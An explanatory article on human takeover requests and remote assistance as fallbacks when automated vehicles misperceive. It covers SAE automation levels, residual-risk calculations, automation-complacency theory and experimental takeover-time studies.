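# Human takeover requests and remote assistance as a fallback when automated vehicles misperceive

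## What it means for a human to be the fallback

A human fallback is a person who drives, or supplies a missing judgement, when an automated vehicle meets a situation that its sensors and software cannot handle. That person may sit behind the steering wheel or at a desk in another state. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers and practitioners agree the role exists because current driving automation cannot realistically handle every traffic situation that a human driver can.

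Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document usually known as J3016. It defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Its six levels, from 0 to 5, describe how much of that task the automation performs. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for human fallback because the person's job is different in each.

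### Low sun and three arrangements

Suppose a car is travelling west at 90 km/h on a rural road late in the afternoon. The sun is just above the road, and its glare washes out the forward cameras. A van has stopped in the lane ahead, but the perception software, which turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions, does not list the van.

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road through cameras alone. The agency summarised its evidence in March 2026 in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It had identified nine crashes by then, one of them fatal. In the crashes its investigators had reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only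 immediately before the crash. The agency was still requesting data from Tesla in July 2026 and had not reached a final finding.

If the car in the glare has Level 2 driver assistance, as SAE defines it, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, does the rest of the driving task and supervises the system. She must see the van, notice that the car is not slowing, and brake, and she cannot count on a warning. SAE's J3016 does not count transient lapses at Levels 1 and 2 as system failures if they stem from a feature's inherent design limits. This exclusion would probably cover a camera that briefly cannot see into the sun, and the driver is responsible for catching the lapse.

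With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may be reading her messages. The automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is engaged, has to detect that the cameras have degraded and issue a takeover request, which signals the person on board to resume driving. SAE gives the example of a failed radar sensor: the ADS issues the request, slows down and keeps driving while the person gets ready. SAE J3016 gives that interval only as "at least several seconds". If the driver never responds, the vehicle may make a controlled stop in its own path, which SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy.

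The Level 3 driver may look away from the road but may not sleep. Even without a takeover request, she must also respond to failures in other vehicle systems that affect driving, according to SAE's table of roles, which the law firm Simmons Wavelength reproduces in *Level of Driving Automation*. A burst tyre would be one example.

*From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) defines driverless operation (Level 4) as requiring the ADS to do all the driving within its permitted conditions and reach a safe stop by itself, without expecting any user to respond. The empty car in the glare should slow down, leave the lane if it can, and switch on its hazard lights. It may also send a query to a remote centre, where a person looks at the camera feed and tells the ADS what is in front of it. That person helps the trip to continue, but immediate safety should not rest on her. The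 British standards body excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance (BSI, 2023). A remote assistant is therefore not a fallback in the technical sense, though she is in the everyday sense, since the car has stopped and is waiting for her.

| | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Conditional automation (Level 3) | Driverless operation (Level 4) |
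|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice | The driver | The ADS, except for failures in other vehicle systems that the driver can perceive | The ADS |
| Who must act | The driver | The ADS until the driver resumes, then the driver | The ADS |
| How soon the person must act | At once, with or without a warning | Within the time that the request allows | No deadline for safety; the trip waits |
| If the person does nothing | The car may drive on into the hazard; some designs brake to a stop when the driver seems absent | The vehicle may stop in its lane | The ADS still has to reach a safe stop |

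SAE assigns a level by the roles the design expects the human and the system to play, so under J3016 a driver who neglects the road is still the driver, no matter how long she does so. A car can therefore meet the definition of Level 2 or Level 3 while its human does nothing useful. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles (2021)* points out that J3016 is not a safety standard, and that a vehicle that did only the minimum it requires at those levels would be unlikely to be safe. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) add in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that users of J3016 complain about its clarity, but concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

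### Permitted conditions and the safe stop

A Level 3 or Level 4 system is designed to drive only under a specific set of conditions, called its operational design domain. SAE's examples include a Level 3 feature for traffic jams on access-controlled freeways, which needs a human to drive again once the traffic clears, and a Level 4 service that covers one mapped part of a city.

Software can easily detect some limits of such a domain, since a map shows where the service area ends and the car measures its own speed. Glare is harder because it may wash out the camera needed to detect it. A developer can exclude severe glare from the domain and still ship a car that drives into it without detecting the glare. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions FSD can recognise and, as a separate item, which it cannot.

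When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 2 the driver has to bring the vehicle to this condition. At Level 3 the person on board has to do so if she judges it necessary, and at Level 4 the ADS has to do it. A Level 3 system that can sometimes pull onto an empty shoulder by itself is still Level 3, because it cannot guarantee the manoeuvre every time it is needed.

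The meaning of "minimal risk condition" is disputed. J3016 allows anything from a stop in the current travel path to a drive back to the depot. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this range makes the definition of Level 4 circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given ADS can manage, then every ADS that can stop achieves it, and no system would be classed as Level 3. The essay proposes replacing the term with two others. The attainable condition is the best that a given ADS can do in its present state. The expected condition is what a vehicle should achieve given the road and the rest of its machinery, regardless of defects in the ADS.

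The essay's test case is a car that loses critical sensors in a collision with a deer. The ADS cannot detect whether the shoulder is free, so it stops in a live lane. This is the attainable condition, but it falls short of the expected one, so the ADS has failed even if it could do no better. The car in the low sun is in much the same position. Its cameras cannot confirm that the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane leaves it in the path of human drivers who are squinting into the same sun. The essay argues that a Level 4 developer promises more than a stop in a live lane, which seems right because the safety of a stop depends on where the car stops.

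### The chain behind every human fallback

A human fallback works only if a sequence of events runs to its end:

1. Perception degrades. In the example, the cameras lose the van.
2. Something detects the problem, whether software or a person.
3. An alert reaches the person, unless she detected the problem herself.
4. She understands the scene around the vehicle.
5. She acts, or gives the right answer.
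6. The vehicle carries out the action before it reaches the hazard.

Every step of a takeover uses up the same limited time. Suppose the van first comes within camera range at 150 metres. At 90 km/h the car covers 25 metres a second, so six seconds remain. If the software takes four of them to detect the glare and sound a chime, the van is 50 metres away when the driver hears it. Hard braking on dry asphalt, at about 8 metres per second squared, needs 39 of those metres. That leaves her 11 metres, or less than half a second, to look up, understand and move her foot. No driver could be expected to manage that, and a crash report that gave only her reaction would leave out the four seconds the software took. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for each of these intervals: from the first appearance of the obscurity to its recognition, from detection to alert, and from alert to disengagement.

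Research on Level 3 automation distinguishes the time budget from the takeover time. The time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment when the system stops driving or the car reaches the hazard. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, identify by a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. They prefer this to the moment when hands return to the wheel because they consider grabbing the wheel closer to a reflex than to a decision. Their measure still stops at step 5, so a driver who promptly swerves into a car in the next lane has a short takeover time. Experiments are needed to determine how long the time budget should be.

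The chain tends to fail at different steps in the three arrangements. At Level 2, steps 2 and 4 usually fall to the same person, so both depend on her attention. Even if software detects the problem, the alert can be too weak for her to notice. According to NHTSA's letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and the agency wants to know why. At Level 3, the software has to get step 2 right, and the person starts step 4 with no picture of the situation because she was allowed to ignore the road. She may not know there is a van, or which lane she is in.

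At Level 4 the remote person sees what the vehicle transmits. If sun glare blinds the cameras, she can't see the road well either, unless the car has other sensors or spare cameras she can use. A driver on board has her own eyes and a sun visor. Step 5 can also fail when every earlier step has worked. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the relevant question to a remote agent, who answered it wrongly, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US crash investigators. At step 6 the connection may drop, so the vehicle needs a way to stop safely without it.

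### Announced and unannounced failures

What the human fallback has to do depends on whether the system detects its own difficulty. In an announced failure, it does, and it issues a takeover request or a call for help that the human has to answer. In an unannounced failure, the system detects nothing and sends no signal, so the human has to notice the problem as well as respond to it.

A person who answers a request for help knows that something is wrong and roughly when it went wrong, but a person who has to notice the vehicle's mistakes unprompted must pick out one bad moment from a long run of good ones, with no cue except the road. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* illustrates the difficulty with a car that has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row: it is hard to believe that any supervisor would be ready to brake at the thousandth.

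Only Level 2 assigns a human to notice when the system misperceives. At Level 3 the driver may be looking at a film when the cameras lose the van, and if the system doesn't request a takeover, nobody is responsible for noticing. At Level 4 there is no driver on board. Shi and colleagues allow for a remote assistant who spots trouble while monitoring a vehicle and steps in unasked, but their framework doesn't require such monitoring while the vehicle stays within its operational design domain. The higher levels thus remove the human detector on the assumption that the software can detect its own errors well enough. That assumption has to be tested empirically, because the definitions of the levels don't establish it.

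A late alert falls between an announced failure and a silent one. A chime half a second before impact is technically a warning, but it leaves the driver almost no time to react and could help only a driver who had already seen the hazard.

Whether the car warns the driver of a failure also depends on the threshold engineers choose for detecting degraded vision. A sensitive threshold catches more real glare but also flags more harmless evening light, causing needless alerts or braking. Lowering the sensitivity reduces these false alarms but lets more failures happen without a warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its thresholds, its counts of correct and false detections, and any trade-offs it observed when it cut false alarms.

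### Remote assistance and remote driving

A distant human can help a vehicle through remote assistance or remote driving, which news reports often confuse. In remote assistance, as SAE defines it, a human gives "information or advice" to a vehicle in driverless operation when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. In remote driving, a human performs part or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. During remote assistance the ADS keeps driving, and the human's support need not be in real time, as *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes. A remote driver has to watch for hazards and can overrule the ADS on steering and speed. Remote driving is therefore not driving automation, according to *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in FAME's European glossary, which follows J3016.

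Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the human's input enters the vehicle's processing, rather than by the equipment the operator uses. They divide that processing into sensing, planning and acting. Input that goes only to sensing or planning is assistance, while input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. In their example, a remote operator with a steering wheel and pedals faces an ambiguous object in the road. If the vehicle uses her steering only as evidence of how she interprets the scene, namely whether she would go around the object or over it, she is assisting, even though she is turning a wheel.

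This makes assistance sound safer than it is. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability (2026)* points out that a situation the ADS cannot manage, which is SAE's condition for remote assistance, could carry unreasonable risk. According to Shi and colleagues, the advice can add to the danger. If the assistant reports that an area is drivable, the vehicle may disregard an object it had already detected there and proceed outside its operational design domain, where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. They make continuous remote monitoring mandatory in that case. If the car in the low sun had detected something ahead, stopped and requested assistance, the assistant might have looked at a washed-out image and replied that the van was only a shadow. The car would then have driven towards the van, with the ADS still the driver under SAE's definition.

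## What reliability calculations and theory predict

The safety that a human fallback adds depends on how often the system fails, how often it detects the failure, and how well the person copes with and without a warning. A short formula combines these quantities:

Unhandled failures per mile = F × [(1 − D) × M + D × R]

The number of unhandled failures per mile is F × [(1 − D) × M + D × R], where F is the number of failures per mile, D is the share of them that the system detects and announces, M is the chance that the human misses an unannounced failure, and R is the chance that she fails after a request. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) uses a simpler version for test vehicles, multiplying the failure rate by the rate at which the human supervisor fails to intervene successfully. The longer version separates announced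 from unannounced failures because M is probably much larger than R. An unhandled failure doesn't always cause a crash, since the lane ahead may be empty.

In a hypothetical example, a car fails once per 10,000 miles and detects 90% of its failures. The human succeeds 99% of the time when the car asks her to take over and 70% when it does not. In a million miles, the car fails 100 times and detects 90 of those failures. On average, she fails to handle 0.9 of the 90 detected failures and 3 of the 10 undetected ones. That leaves 3.9 unhandled failures, or one per 256,000 miles, and 77% of them are failures the car did not detect.

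With these numbers, better detection helps far more than better responses to requests. If the car detected 99% of its failures, unhandled failures would fall to one per 775,000 miles. If the human instead became ten times as reliable after a request, they would fall only to one per 324,000 miles. Yet most design studies still concern the content, form and timing of takeover requests, according to *From Awareness to Intent* (2026).

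The formula also shows the effect of letting the driver look away. A Level 3 driver who is absorbed in a film may miss every unannounced failure, which makes M 100% and raises the rate of unhandled failures to one per 92,000 miles. The software would have to detect 97% of its failures, instead of 90%, to return the rate to one per 256,000 miles.

### When failures become rarer

Suppose engineers make the failures ten times rarer, one per 100,000 miles, and change nothing else in the car. If the human responded as well as before, unhandled failures would also become ten times rarer. But if she pays less attention, and her success without a warning falls from 70% to 40%, unhandled failures become about 5.7 times rarer, at one per 1.45 million miles.

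That is still a large gain. The result can be worse for a car that never warns its driver, as another set of invented numbers shows:

| Miles per failure | Share the human catches | Miles per unhandled failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 70% | about 17,000 |
| 100,000 | 40% | about 167,000 |

The second car fails a fifth as often as the first but is slightly more dangerous, because its driver is six times as likely to miss each failure. Koopman and Osyk expect a similar effect in road testing. They argue that people's ability to supervise varies non-linearly with the failure rate, so supervision gets harder as the automation matures.

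MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, goes further and suggests that systems relying on human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones, because drivers need time to grasp a situation and lack formal training. The formula cannot produce that result for the same vehicle, since a person who catches some failures is better than nobody. MITRE's claim therefore depends on something the formula leaves out. For example, it seems plausible that a driver could intervene wrongly when nothing is amiss, or that a developer could release weaker software because a driver is there to catch its mistakes.

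All of this depends on whether M rises as failures become rarer. The fall from 70% to 40% was an assumption, but two bodies of theory give reasons to expect a fall.

### Bainbridge's argument

The older argument comes from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants with some examples from flight decks. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that enlarges the problem. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators then have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

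Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance and concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor that source, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. In a car, that person is the driver, who gets no warning of the failure.

Taking over is also hard because physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to correct and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. Such an expert lacks a current picture of the process too. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas a driver who receives a takeover request has only seconds. These problems should raise R as well,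 which the worked example did not include. If R went from 1% to 5% while M rose to 60%, the tenfold reduction in failures would make the car only 3.7 times safer.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most operator training. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The stopped van in the low sun, six seconds away, is such a case.

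Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to cars better than others. Most drivers still drive manually some of the time, so their skills should fade more slowly than a plant operator's. Bainbridge also thought it impossible for a person to check a computer in real time when it decides better and faster than they do, but a driver can see a van without following the software's calculations. Her point about rare events seems to apply to cars, because the road changes constantly but the automation almost never makes the mistake the driver is watching for. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review built on case studies from three domains, finds that the ironies persist even though technology has become faster and more reliable, but such case studies cannot show how steeply M rises.

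The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. The formula depends on a different claim, that people detect a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer, even at the same point in the watch. An experiment that varied how often the automation fails while keeping the length of the drive fixed could refute this claim without refuting the vigilance decrement. If drivers caught the same share of failures over a wide range of failure rates, M would be roughly constant, and a tenfold improvement in the software would bring close to a tenfold improvement in safety. The claim about skills could be tested by comparing how well people take over after months of using automation with how well people take over when they have been driving themselves.

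### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed a single model of both, based on attention. Complacency means checking the automation too little. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A complacent driver would therefore miss a rare event because she is doing something else, such as reading a message, whereas Bainbridge predicted that an operator would miss it even with nothing else to do.

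Experience does little to correct a driver who looks away from the road. At 60 miles an hour, the car travels a thirtieth of a mile during a two-second glance at a phone. If it fails once per 10,000 miles, the chance of a failure beginning during that glance is about one in 300,000, and the car would warn her nine times out of ten. She could look away many times a day for years without consequence. "Complacency" may not be a fair word for this, since she is responding sensibly to what she has seen of the car. But her estimate of the risk is based on how often the car fails, and the harm also depends on what happens when it does.

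Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. A person may fail to act because no alarm has sounded, or may follow wrong advice. A driver whose dashboard display shows an empty lane may dismiss a faint shape in the glare as a shadow. A remote assistant could make the same mistake if her task were to confirm an answer generated by the vehicle.

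In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues object to the usual diagnosis of "over-reliance" because they think the term can misdescribe the causes of people's errors and so lead to training or procedures that don't address some of them. The objection seems right for cars, since telling a driver to trust the system less will not help much if she looked at the road and the display misled her about what she saw.

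If drivers with no other task missed as many failures as busy drivers, that would be evidence against the complacency theory. Researchers could refute automation bias in a particular case by showing that people without the aid made as many errors on the same difficult scenes, which would mean that the errors came from the difficulty of the scenes rather than from the aid.

There is also reason to doubt that M keeps rising indefinitely. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader. They warn that readers might grow less attentive as the software improves, but add that readers see so few cancers missed by the software that they may not notice an improvement, and so may not change their behaviour. In the first worked example, a driver who covers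 10,000 miles a year meets an unannounced failure about once in ten years, or once in a hundred years after the tenfold improvement. Failures this rare would teach her little, although she would notice that takeover requests had become rarer. Perhaps most of the decline in attention happens earlier, as failures go from weekly to yearly, and later improvements reduce attention only a little, but theory alone can't settle this.

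### When the same scene misleads both

Engineers like redundancy because the probabilities of independent errors multiply. If the software misses one hazard in 10,000 and the driver independently misses one in 1,000, both should miss the same hazard only once in ten million. Engineers use the same reasoning when they combine sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for fewer than one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. It calculates that if the subsystems fail independently, testing each separately cuts the required data from on the order of a billion examples to about 100,000. The paper acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but argues that failures should still be approximately independent because it treats missed objects and phantom objects as separate errors.

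Software engineers once hoped that independently written versions of a program would fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that this assumption proved untenable, and that assessors have to measure the actual dependence, which is hard. A human and a camera differ more than two programs do, but their failures may also coincide because low sun impairs both.

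Strigini and colleagues give the correction for cases where the human and the machine examine the same scene separately:

Chance that both miss = (average machine miss rate × average human miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the scenes that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the person. For example, suppose (these numbers are invented too) that 1% of a car's encounters with stopped vehicles happen in severe glare. In clear light the software misses one in 100,000 and the driver one in 1,000. In glare the software misses one in 100 and the driver one in ten. Averaged over all encounters, the software misses about one in 9,100 and the driver one in 500. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted rate of one joint miss in about 4.6 million encounters. The actual rate is about one in 100,000, which is 46 times as high, and nearly all the joint misses happen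 in glare. The difference arises because glare affects both the software and the driver, even though neither influences the other.

M is the miss rate on failures that have actually happened, so the residual-risk formula does not assume that human and software errors are independent. Estimating M from how often people miss hazards in general introduces that assumption. In the glare example, the driver misses 0.2% of all stopped vehicles but 9% of those the software has missed, so M is 9%. An estimate based on a study of how well drivers spot hazards on ordinary roads would be too low by a factor of about 45.

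Strigini and colleagues give an illustrative example in which 90% of X-rays are easy and 10% are difficult, numbers they call realistic in order of magnitude. Their figures imply that the reader gets 16% of cancers wrong when the software has marked them correctly and 46% wrong when it has not. Some of that gap could be automation bias, and some arises because the difficult X-rays are difficult for both the reader and the software. They caution that averages cannot separate the two causes. The same two causes are also hard to separate in a crash where a driver and her car both failed to detect a van.

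The covariance can also be negative. Strigini and colleagues point out that software especially good at detecting the cancers human readers find hardest could be very useful even if it did worse on most others. By the same logic, a radar that still works in fog may help a driver more than a better camera that fails in the same conditions as the driver. For ambiguous scenes, such as a pale trailer against a pale sky, the covariance needs to be measured separately. The direct test is to mix scenes on which the software failed with similar scenes on which it succeeded, and compare how often people misjudge each kind.

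### What a clean test record can establish

Companies test automated vehicles on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person who watches the automation and intervenes when needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains why M and D can't simply be read from the logs of these tests. The logs record disengagements, in which control passes from the automation to the human, whether the car or the driver started it. Some disengagements are unnecessary and happen because the driver was nervous or the ride was uncomfortable. Some dangerous moments are missing from the logs because neither the car nor the driver recognised them and luck prevented a crash. In the first worked example, a million miles would produce 90 announced failures, 7 that the driver caught unaided and 3 that nobody caught. If those 3 did no damage, the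 log would show 97 disengagements and no misses by the driver.

Even a perfect log would contain too few cases to show that the human's miss rate is low. If the human misses a share p of failures, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, 3/n approximates the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular adverse event.

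Only unannounced failures count as trials here, so miles without one add no trials. Suppose a company drives a million miles in the car of the first example, meets 10 unannounced failures, and its drivers catch all 10. The sample is small enough to need the exact calculation, which gives an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate, so the record is compatible with a driver who misses one such failure in four. To bring the bound down to 1%, the drivers would have to catch 300 failures in a row, which would take 30 million miles. If engineers made failures ten times rarer, it would take 300 million miles.

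A company could count crashes directly instead of estimating human reliability separately, but that also requires very long test distances. Koopman (2018) estimated that testing against a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles would take three to ten times that distance. The upper end is about a billion miles, equivalent to some 25 round trips on every road in the world.

According to Zhao and colleagues, a 95% bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability requires a prior belief, and they show how an assessor can safely use a modest one, such as confidence in a simple emergency-stop system that engineers have verified by conventional methods. This may help with the car, but it is hard to see what would play the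 same role for a driver's attention, since nobody can verify a person the way engineers verify a system.

Reliability engineers often save time by making failures more frequent in tests than in service. When a human is part of the system, this changes what they want to measure. To keep the X-ray trial behind Strigini and colleagues' model reasonably short, cancers made up a much larger share of cases than the under 1% found in screening. Strigini and colleagues warn that this may have altered how the readers performed. Similarly, a driver who has met one staged failure will be watching for the next. Later tests of the same driver are therefore not independent trials of an unsuspecting person, so 300 such trials need about 300 drivers.

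## Experiments on takeover requests and time budgets

When the car announces a failure, the remaining uncertainty is whether the driver can act in time. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on this case, nearly all in driving simulators. They usually report how long drivers take to act rather than how often they fail, so readers have to estimate R, the chance of failure after a request, from the spread of those times.

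### One study, step by step

Many later experiments borrowed their time budget or measures from *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). The 32 participants, all BMW employees, sat in a complete car body on a moving platform. Each first drove by hand, practised switching the automation on and off, and learned what a takeover request looked and sounded like. The car then drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The experimenters told participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it issued a request.

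Participants worked on a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console to keep their eyes off the road, for 30 seconds at a time with a minute's rest in between. After about 14 minutes, during one of these tasks, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the instrument panel. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed an accident in the lane, five seconds away for half the participants and seven seconds away for the rest. Drivers could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, though they had to look to find that out.

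Cameras, an eye tracker and the simulator's sensors recorded when each driver looked up, touched the wheel, and first braked or steered. They also recorded whether drivers checked their mirrors and blind spot, and how sharply the car moved. A comparison group drove the same route manually and encountered the accident without a warning sound.

The researchers excluded four drivers because the accident had caught their attention, which left 15 with a five-second budget and 13 with seven seconds. Drivers with five seconds braked after 2.06 seconds on average and steered after 2.27, compared with 3.10 and 3.65 for those with seven seconds. The first input, whether braking or steering, came after an average of 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 with the longer one. Drivers given the two extra seconds therefore responded about 0.8 seconds later and had about 1.2 seconds more for the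 manoeuvre.

### What counts as taking over

Gold and colleagues ignored small movements of the wheel and pedal because these only steady the car or barely slow it. Other researchers use different endpoints for takeover time. The international standard, ISO 21959, defines it as the time from the request to "the start of manual driving", and Liang and colleagues found two readings of that phrase in their 2026 review of 100 articles. Some researchers take it to mean physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel, while others require a deliberate input. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, for example, the measurement ends when the driver presses a "takeover" button, which she could do before understanding anything about the road.

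The choice of which driver response to time can change a study's conclusion as well as its numbers. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly varied with the scenario. If busy traffic makes drivers slower to steer but not slower to grab the wheel, a researcher who times only the grab will conclude that traffic makes no difference.

The meaning of "takeover time" also varies between papers. Gold and colleagues use "take-over time" in their abstract for the time budget. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, which reports tests with real vehicles, uses "takeover time" for the interval between the driver's intervention and the collision, which is closer to the opposite of the usual meaning.

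### Averages from 129 studies

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled the most results, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and counted braking, steering or pressing a button as a takeover. Only five of the studies used a real car.

The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long people wait when they have plenty of time. Individual drivers must vary more than the range suggests, because each figure is a group average, although Liang and colleagues' review describes the figures as takeover cases.

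Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of one change at a time:

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time | Studies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Device in the driver's hand | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with an alert driver who has no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
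| Traffic around the car | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Holding a device delays takeover far more than looking at one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the arm movement, which takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted or head-up display instead. Listening or thinking hard did not significantly change takeover time.

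Körber and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment, according to figures in Liang and colleagues' review. Young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation raised these times only to 2.76 and 3.66 seconds, and older drivers were about as fast as young ones. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age, although some of their studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. They suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they do not have to.

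The evidence on traffic is less settled than it appears in the table. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports the opposite effect, with takeover times about 11% shorter for each step up in traffic volume. This is possibly because scenarios with more traffic are also more urgent in some experiments. Urgency has a large effect, and the two can easily be confused in a comparison across studies. Körber's experiment seems to be better evidence because it varied the traffic within one design.

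A silent icon clearly works poorly for alerting a driver who is looking at something else. Beyond that, the choice of signal matters less than designers might hope. For instance, drivers did not respond faster when requests indicated where the hazard was, though this information may help them respond better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that further work on new signals may bring only small gains, and that preparing and training drivers deserves more effort.

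### Why the slow drivers matter more than the average

The most consistent result in the table is that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between ability and motivation, since a driver with time to spare checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat before she takes the wheel. A six-second takeover time may therefore mean that she could not act sooner, or that she saw no need to.

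Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers with no hazard approaching. Twenty-six drivers either read a newspaper or watched the system until it prompted them to resume control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to Claims Journal (2017), and those who were reading responded more slowly and less consistently. The prompts came every 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), so even the slowest driver is unlikely to have forgotten that another was due. In a later paper, *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues reported that having no time pressure added a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds to takeover times, depending on what the driver was doing.

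The 25.7-second delay undermines any plan that assumes a driver will respond to a request at once, although it does not show that she would wait that long while her car approached a wreck. A driver who does not realize that a request is urgent will respond as if it were not, and a chime alone does not tell her how far away the hazard is.

A manufacturer cannot design for the average, because the average driver is not the one who crashes. Suppose that takeover times average 2.72 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail on the slow side. If their standard deviation is one second, about one driver in 430 will still have done nothing after seven seconds. If it is two seconds, the figure is about one in 26. The mean is identical in both cases, and R differs by a factor of nearly 17. (The standard deviations are invented, and the true shape of the far tail is unknown.)

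Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a long mean takeover time also tend to have a wide spread, with a correlation of 0.82, so averages give some information about slow drivers. But they say their analysis cannot be used to set a safe time budget, since crashes may come from extremes such as a driver who has fallen asleep. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes 2.72 seconds as generally considered the minimum for a safe takeover. This misreads the figure, because a large share of drivers will not yet have touched the controls at that point.

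### How far ahead would the car have to know?

At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres every second, which turns modest takeover times into long stretches of road:

| Time after the request | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|
| 2.72 s, the mean of the study averages | 98 m |
| 7 s, the longer budget in Gold and colleagues' study | 253 m |
| 10 s, a budget in use on the road | 361 m |
| 25.7 s, the slowest self-paced driver | 928 m |

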